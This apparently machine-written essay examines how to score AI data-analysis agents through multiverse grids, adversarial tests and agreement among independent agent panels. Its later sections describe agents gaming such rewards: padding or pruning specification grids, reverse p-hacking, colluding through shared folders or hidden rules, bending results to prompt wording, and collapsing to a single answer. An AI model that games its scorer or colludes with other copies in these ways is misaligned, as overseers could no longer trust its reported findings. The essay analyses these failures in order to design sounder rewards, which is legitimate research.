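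Repeated runs on the same input gave between 281 and 317 decision points, differing mostly in the rare ones. All 40 points that more than ten analyses had reached in one full run appeared again in another. The tool's display shows which choices matter to the result but deliberately hides which way each option moves it. A reviewer therefore can't accept or reject an option based on its result, just as they couldn't with a grid fixed in advance.

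### Does the share of agreement mean anything?

Steegen and colleagues, who introduced multiverse analysis, did not intend it to produce a score. They wrote in 2016 that it "does not produce a single value summarizing the evidential value of the data" (quoted by Linde, Sun and Chan, 2026, in *IPMAN*). Steegen and colleagues did suggest ways to calculate such a value, including averaging the p-values, and Simonsohn and colleagues designed specification-curve analysis partly to give one verdict on the whole curve. Linde and colleagues describe the underlying dispute as being over whether the estimates mean anything apart from the choices that produced them.

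The main objection is that a grid of specifications is not a random sample of possible truths. How often an estimate appears depends on how many options the auditor listed for each choice, so its frequency doesn't make it more likely to be correct. An average can also hide the most important disagreement between specifications. Paper J's 47% combines two groups of 96 specifications. The claim held in 94% of one group but only 1% of the other, which compared each unit with itself over time. Readers need to know which comparison is right, and they can't learn that from the average.

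Invalid specifications can raise or lower the share that supports a claim. Linde and colleagues recount a dispute over a 2025 study by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, who counted significant estimates across 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in political science lack robustness. Auspurg replied that many of these specifications were poorly justified and some violated regression assumptions. Removing most of the unjustified ones made the estimates more stable. Invalid specifications can also make a weak claim look stronger. In one of the ten papers Gao and Xiao audited, 25% of specifications supported the claim with conventional standard errors, which tend to be too small when data come from few groups. With a method suited to such data, the figure was 17%.

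Supporters of the share argue that it shows sceptics how many reasonable analyses agree with the published one. But a low share doesn't make a claim false. In the ten-paper audit, Gao and Xiao note that researchers may reasonably disagree about whether an alternative specification is needed or how much weight it deserves. In the 324-paper audit, they point out that some defensible choices add noise or change what the estimate measures. They also worry that if readers expect a result to survive every check, authors will report only the checks it passes. An agent trained to raise its share would have the same incentive.

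The audit may be more useful for grading what the agent disclosed. In the 324 papers, authors said nothing about 42% of the choices that agents judged most threatening to the papers' claims. A scorer could have the agent name the choices its conclusion depends on, then check them against the grid. A null result could then earn as much as a positive finding. The scorer would reward each named choice that changes the conclusion and deduct points for those that don't, so the agent couldn't score well by listing everything.

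Seeing a few alternatives can also help people who choose among an agent's outputs. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 48 people in which some saw a single analysis with an extreme result and others saw several analyses. Those who saw several relied less on the extreme result and ended with beliefs closer to the median. The questions had no known answer, so the study couldn't test whether those beliefs were more accurate.

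### Searching for the analysis that breaks a claim

Most runs in a full grid test combinations that barely change the result. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose using agents to look directly for ways a claim could fail, such as confounding, measurement error or reliance on one arbitrary choice. Every result would come with the best attempt to refute it, and reviewers could run their own agents on the submitted code. They cite POPPER as evidence that agents can design such tests, but want agents to design new experiments too, because POPPER only reanalyses existing data.

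In one demonstration of how easily agents can produce opposite conclusions, two agents analyzed the same US health survey. One was asked to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first estimated that depression scores were 0.045 points lower with an extra 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), while the second estimated that they were 0.005 points higher (p = 0.855).

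These results conflict less than they appear to from their p-values. On the same scale, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.05 to +0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's null result is therefore too imprecise to refute the claim.

A reward for breaking claims has to account for this difference. Suppose a scorer rewards a second agent whenever it finds a defensible specification in which the claimed effect isn't significant. If the effect is real and the agent can try 12 specifications, each with 80% power and with estimates correlated at 0.7, it can find such a specification 52% of the time by p-hacking in reverse. The scorer should instead require evidence that the original analysis was wrong, such as a failed placebo test or a better-justified specification whose estimate is clearly different. It should also penalise the second agent for the tests it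 runs, as it would the first.

A targeted search can find problems that a grid misses. The decisive problem in Paper J was a failed placebo test, which was not one of the choices in the grid. But a search that finds nothing proves little unless the agent is competent. The scorer can measure the agent's competence by giving it some claims with planted flaws and recording how many of the flaws it catches.

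### Stacking the grid

All these audits examined finished analyses, and no published study appears to have trained a research agent on a multiverse score. One obstacle is the cost of building the grids, which would be about $480,000 for 8,642 tasks, the number in Fisher-R1, at the ten-paper audit's median of $56. All attempts at the same task could share a grid, however. Training would also give an agent thousands of chances to learn which kinds of grid favor its findings. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) lists selective construction of the multiverse as a persistent problem even for human researchers.

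An agent that helps to build the grid can pad it. Suppose it adds 12 near-copies of the $40 specification, each capping extreme earnings at a slightly different level. The share of specifications that are significant with the published sign rises from 8% to 54%, and the median moves to $40, so the reported estimate looks typical. The permutation test doesn't catch the padding either. Thirteen of the 24 estimates are now almost identical, so the median always falls among them, both in the real data and in every shuffle. The p-value for the whole curve therefore drops from about 0.35 to 0.03, the same as for the single specification.

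Padding can also happen by accident. Paper A's 216 specifications gave only 191 distinct estimates, and Gao and Xiao note that their measure counts each specification once, however similar it is to others. The scorer can count specifications as one if their estimates stay nearly equal in every shuffle. ForkSCOPE's rules for merging options could help, but the tool keeps options separate in uncertain cases, so some duplicates would remain.

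Leaving out an option is harder to detect. If the agent omits the average of months 1 to 12, all eight remaining estimates are positive, and the share with the same sign rises from 83% to 100%. The scorer can prevent this by having a separate agent list the choices, as Gao and Xiao did in both of their audits, but that agent may also miss some. When Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents questions from an earlier study of human analysts, none used an approach that 58% of the human teams had chosen, though the wording of the instructions may have discouraged it. Combining lists from several models, human experts and past code would miss fewer options.

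An agent that picks its own questions can avoid disagreement between specifications by choosing questions where they all have the same bias. If more motivated people are more likely to join a programme and the data contain no measure of motivation, every specification is confounded in the same way, and a test on held-out data would miss this too. The reported estimate is then close to the median across specifications, and adding more specifications only makes the false claim look more robust.

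A placebo test can expose this bias. If the people who joined were already earning $40 a month more before the programme began, the programme can't explain that gap. The scorer should choose the placebo outcome, because an agent could pick one that motivation doesn't affect, such as height.

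## Agreement among independently run AI analysts

The choice of specifications for a multiverse can be biased too. A scorer can avoid making that choice by giving several agents the same data and question, running them separately, and rewarding each one for matching the others. The scorer doesn't need to know the true answer, and agents get the same reward for agreeing on a null result as for agreeing on a positive finding.

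For verdicts, the simplest reward is the share of the other analysts who reached the same conclusion. If seven of ten agents conclude that the job-training programme raises earnings, each of the seven matches six of the nine others and receives 0.67. The three dissenters receive 0.22 each. For estimates, the scorer can measure how far each agent's report lies from the average of the others' reports, so that an agent can't pull the target toward its own estimate.

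Rewarding agreement can still reward p-hacking, because all the agents have the same data. If each of them searches the 20 outcomes and reports the one with the smallest p-value, they all report the same outcome and earn full marks for the same false finding. Rewarding agreement does seem to discourage agents from choosing an odd specification that makes a useless programme look effective, because the result will rarely match what anyone else reports.

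### When agreement is evidence of truth

The mathematical case for trusting a majority dates from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If 11 analysts each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 25% of the time, which is less often than a single analyst. Agreement is therefore good evidence only if each analyst does better than chance and the analysts don't make the same mistakes.

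The cost of shared mistakes is easiest to calculate for estimates. Let each of n analysts have an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two analysts' errors. The variance of their average adds up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divides by n²:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m fully independent analysts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent analysts that the group is worth:

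m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten analysts with an error correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Error correlation | 3 analysts are worth | 10 analysts are worth | 100 analysts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Analysts who use the same dataset share its sampling error. If that error is $18 a month in the job-training trial, and each analyst's choices add an independent error of $12, the correlation between any two analysts' errors is 18²/(18² + 12²), or 0.69. Ten reports then give about as much information as 1.4 fully independent ones. Averaging more reports shrinks the $12 error toward zero but does not reduce the $18 error.

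### How much human teams and AI analysts disagree

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* recounts the best-known human test, in which Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine didn't. A matching reward, equal to the share of other teams that reached the same result, would have given each of the twenty teams 0.68 and each of the nine 0.29, without any evidence about which group was right.

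Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, but according to Alizadeh and colleagues, only eight of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions. A scorer that compares conclusions may therefore find broad agreement among teams whose estimates have opposite signs.

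*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* repeated a similar exercise about 5,000 times with AI agents. It used two Claude and two Qwen models from 2025 and three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, and US election surveys. Agents used the surveys to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Every agent had to estimate the same specified quantity, so differences couldn't arise from answering different questions. The estimates from the survey data still ranged from negative to positive, even among analyses that passed an audit by another model.

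The researchers also varied the instructions, telling some agents that the hypothesis was probably false, telling others that it was probably true, and explicitly ordering others to search for support. For the survey data, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher under the strongest orders than under the sceptical prompt. For the programming trial, the difference was 66 points. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. The choice of model also affected the results, especially for the red-card data and the programming trial.

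The auditor rejected 57% of runs with the strongest orders and 23% of runs with neutral instructions. These rejections narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A scorer can't rely on such an audit to make agreement trustworthy, because if every agent gets the same slanted prompt, the analyses that pass can still be biased in the same direction.

### Ninety percent agreement, before and after

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to Claude Code (on Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (on GPT-5.5). Each agent analysed the data 20 times. With a neutral prompt, 18 of Claude Code's 20 runs concluded that the data did not support the hypothesis. When the prompt asked for the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, 18 of 20 concluded that the data supported it. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a rise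 that could be due to chance.

A matching reward would have been the same for both sets of runs. In each set, every run in the majority agreed with 17 of the other 19 runs and would have received 0.89.

Most of the shift came from plans that left out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. Under the neutral prompt, several plans stated a rule, such as requiring at least four of six coefficients to be significantly negative. Under the other prompt, 12 of the 20 plans stated no rule, and at least ten of those runs found support. Codex's verdicts changed much less, from three in support to five. The scorer can remove this weakness by comparing only the estimates, then computing the verdict itself from a rule fixed in advance.

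Fixing the verdict rule doesn't help when agents share a mistake in the analysis. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* measures such mistakes on synthetic data with a known answer. The exposure has no effect in one version of its medical data, and in another it raises the odds of throat cancer by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9. An analyst finds this effect by adjusting for patients' characteristics from before the exposure. Adjusting for later clinic visits and medication, which the exposure affects, hides much of the harm.

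Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 consistently reported harm when the files labeled the exposure as alcohol, but not when they labeled it as COVID-19 vaccination and kept the same numbers. GLM-5.2 reported harm in 100% of alcohol runs and 12% of vaccine runs. In the vaccine runs, GLM-5.2 preferred an analysis with the misleading adjustment 72% of the time, Claude 66% and Gemini only 8%. Gemini's verdicts therefore probably shifted mainly because it read the estimates differently. GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the misleading adjustment, and its verdict didn't depend on the label.

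If a panel had one run from each model and only GPT-5.6 Sol reported the harm, the matching reward would give each of the three wrong agents 0.67 and GPT-5.6 Sol nothing. All four models, each from a different developer, had rated alcohol the more likely cause of cancer before seeing any data. Labels also shifted the models' conclusions in the same direction on election data. The models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, reported more manipulation when the election was labeled Venezuelan than when it was labeled American.

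### Training a model on the majority's answer

Researchers have used agreement as a training reward for mathematics and science questions, though apparently not yet for data analysis. The model answers each question several times, and every attempt that gives the most common answer earns 1, while the rest earn 0. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, 2025) prove that training on this reward makes the model converge on whichever answer it was already most likely to give, even if that answer is wrong.

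Such training can still raise accuracy. For example, a model might give its most common answer 60% of the time on each of 100 questions. That answer is right on 60 questions and wrong on the other 40, where the model gives the right answer 20% of the time. Before training, its accuracy is 0.6 × 60 + 0.2 × 40, or 44%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, average accuracy rises 16 points to 60%, but the average doesn't show that the model no longer gets any of the other 40 questions right.

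The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, for three open-weight models that Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested.

| Model | One answer, untrained | Majority of four answers, untrained | Trained on majority answers | Trained on an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 47.0% | 49.6% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.6% | 66.2% | 67.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

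Training on majority answers worked as well here as training on the answer key, but the runs were short, and the researchers also report that performance collapses as training continues. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained for longer and found that majority rewards helped only models with extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, but its performance collapsed after about 500 steps as it converged toward a single output.

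Zhang, Yao and colleagues describe the extreme case of a model that answers "0" to every mathematics problem. All its attempts agree, so they all earn the full reward. A model that starts doing this may not stop, like the search agent that refused every question. A research agent would do the equivalent by writing "no effect" for every dataset.

CoVo rewards an attempt when its intermediate steps point toward its final answer. On one benchmark, 82% of the steps in correct solutions did, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. But CoVo's accuracy on MATH-500 was only 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than that of majority training. It might also fail when a misconception in the model affects a solution from the first step, because the solution would look consistent throughout.

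Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests a moderate amount of wrong consensus does little harm if the target stays fixed. They replaced some correct answers in the key with the model's own most common wrong answer. Performance stayed close to normal when up to 30% of the key was wrong, and Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when 70% was wrong. But with a majority reward, the target changes as the model does. Rewarding an agent for matching a fixed panel of other models would stop it from shifting the consensus toward "0", though the agent would still learn any mistakes the panel makes consistently.

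Llama3.2-3B failed under majority rewards alone, but it improved when the researchers first trained it on worked solutions with verified answers. It improved more when they trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the worked solutions. The majority reward worked once the model had learned enough from other sources to answer correctly often.

### Filtering answers instead of voting on them

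The table also shows that voting adds little accuracy. Three independent solvers who were each right 76.4% of the time would reach 86% by majority vote, but four answers from Qwen2.5-7B reached only 77.6%. The model gets some problems right on almost every attempt and others wrong on almost every attempt, so most of its errors are repeated on the same problems.

Agreement is more useful for deciding which answers to trust. In a hypothetical example, five analysts each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. On 60 straightforward questions, each analyst is right 95% of the time. On the other 40, which involve a tempting mistake, each is right 40% of the time. Within each group of questions, the analysts' errors are independent.

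| Method | Questions answered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst | 100 | 73% |
| Majority of five | 100 | 73% |
| Accept only unanimous answers | 50 | 94% |

Voting among the analysts corrects errors on straightforward questions but adds about as many on questions with a tempting mistake. Requiring unanimity discards most of the questions with a tempting mistake, because the analysts rarely all agree on them. The scorer can send the discarded half of the questions to a human or collect more data, and shouldn't penalise the agents who disagreed.

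The filter fails when the model makes the same mistake too often. If GLM-5.2 reports the vaccine's harm in 12% of runs on each dataset, all five runs will miss it 53% of the time. Explaining the task better helps more than adding runs. When the researchers stated that they wanted the total effect of the exposure and marked the later visits and medication as "post-exposure", GLM-5.2 reported the harm 46% of the time. At that rate, all five runs would miss it about 5% of the time.

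Unanimity also loses its value if training rewards it, since agents could then learn to agree on questions where they used to differ.

### Paying for informative answers

A reward for matching another analyst's report can lead an honest analyst to hide a rare discovery. Suppose five of 100 job-training programmes work, and two analysts test one programme on separate samples, each with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. If the first analyst gets a significant result, the programme has a 46% chance of working, and the second analyst has a 0.46 × 0.8 + 0.54 × 0.05, or 39%, chance of also getting a significant result. Reporting "no effect" would match the second analyst 61% of the time, so the first analyst gets a higher expected reward by concealing the result.

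Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, rewards an analyst for how well its report predicts another analyst's report. The scorer converts a report of "effect" into a 39% prediction that the other analyst will report an effect, and a report of "no effect" into a 6% prediction. It then grades the prediction with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. After a significant result, the expected penalty is 0.24 for honestly reporting "effect" and 0.35 for falsely reporting "no effect", so the honest report scores better even though it is the less common one.

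This holds only if the other analyst is honest too. If both always write "no effect" without looking at the data, each prediction of 6% is nearly perfect and the penalty is about 0.003. They therefore score better than two honest analysts, whose penalty averages about 0.07.

Peer prediction also requires the scorer to know the base rate, the power and the false-alarm rate. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, avoids this by asking each respondent for two things: an answer, and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

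ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. If 30% of analysts report an effect and everyone predicted 15%, that answer earns ln 2, or 0.69. "No effect" has a 70% share against a prediction of 85%, and earns −0.19. The minority answer scores higher because it is *more common than people expected*, which suggests that those who gave it had learned something from the data. A second payment rewards accurate predictions.

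In the standard version, the two payments add up to zero across the group. A group that writes "no effect" every time, and predicts that everyone will, also gets zero, so its members lose nothing by skipping the analysis. The theory behind the serum also assumes many respondents who start from the same beliefs about the population, a condition that a scorer with five agents is far from meeting.

Scorers can penalise agents that give the same answer to every question, but this doesn't catch agents that answer from shared expectations. Agents that answer "harm" for alcohol and "no harm" for vaccines vary their answers and predict one another's well without looking at the data. Both methods reward information that analysts have in common, and analysts can get that information from the wording of the question as easily as from the data.

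### Ways to agree without finding the truth

The easiest way to match other analysts is to use the standard textbook method. In the job-training trial, most agents might drop participants with no follow-up data and estimate a gain of $40 a month. One agent notices that people who failed to find work often skipped the follow-up survey, corrects for this, and gets $10. The scorer could use the multiverse formula for closeness to the median, with the same $18 standard error but with the average of the other agents' estimates as the target. In a panel of ten, the careful agent would then score 0.19 and the rest would each score 0.83, so training would teach agents not to correct for such problems.

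Agents can also default to the choices made in published work. In the runs by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code restricted its sample to the 13 countries of the original immigration study half the time, compared with a quarter of the human teams. Like the human teams, the agents could search the web, so separate runs could find the same paper. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, some agents recalled the published red-card findings instead of analysing the data. When two agents repeat findings they remember from the same paper, their agreement adds no evidence beyond what the paper provides.

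Copies of a model may also communicate, for example by leaving notes in a shared folder. The environment can prevent this by giving each run its own storage and blocking access to the others' outputs. But copies trained together don't need to exchange messages to agree, because training could strengthen any rule that every copy can apply, such as reporting an effect when the dataset has an even number of rows.

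A scorer can make such rules fail by giving each analyst a different random part of the data, with the rows shuffled and the names disguised. The analysts then also have separate sampling errors, so their agreement is closer to a replication, although each analyst has less statistical power. The scorer can also plant an effect in some copies of the data and check that the consensus changes. Neither step detects the missing follow-up data, because every part of the dataset has the same gap.

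### What mixing model families can fix

Using models from several developers reduces the errors that come from one model's habits. On the immigration question, Claude Code usually put the number of immigrants living in a country and the number arriving into one statistical model, while Codex usually analysed them separately. A panel with both agents would show whether that choice affects the result. It would also have exposed the effect of the confirming prompt, under which most of Claude Code's runs supported the hypothesis and most of Codex's didn't.

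The gain from mixing model families depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.7 between two runs of the same model and 0.4 between runs of models from different families. Ten runs of one model are then equivalent to 1.4 independent analysts, while two runs from each of five models are equivalent to 2.0. If the correlation between models were only 0.1, the ten mixed runs would be equivalent to 4.0.

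No one seems to have measured these correlations for data analysis, but there are signs that they aren't small. Alizadeh and colleagues compared pairs of specifications by dividing the number of analytic choices they shared by the number that appeared in either one. The median was 0.55 between Claude Code and Codex, 0.45 between Codex and human teams, and 0.38 between Claude Code and human teams. When the agents combined several survey questions into one scale, both also produced different estimates from the human teams, probably because both built the scale more uniformly. Similar choices don't always produce similar errors, but they make shared errors more likely. Adding some human analyses to the panel would test for shared errors.

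Mixing model families does not correct for flaws in the data, a slanted prompt or beliefs that all the models learned from similar text. Varying the question works better against shared beliefs. The scorer can give half the panel the real variable names and the other half neutral ones, such as "exposure X". If the two halves reach different verdicts, agreement within each half is weak evidence about the data.

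Someone could also try several panels and keep the one that agrees on the desired answer, so the scorer should fix the panel beforehand and count every run. Vaccaro proposes a similar approach for experiments on language models.

A mixed panel still outvotes its best member when the others share a mistake. The scorer could give more weight to agents that do well on simulated data with the same kind of trap, which would have favoured GPT-5.6 Sol in the vaccine task. But this weighting requires an answer key, which the agreement reward was meant to make unnecessary.
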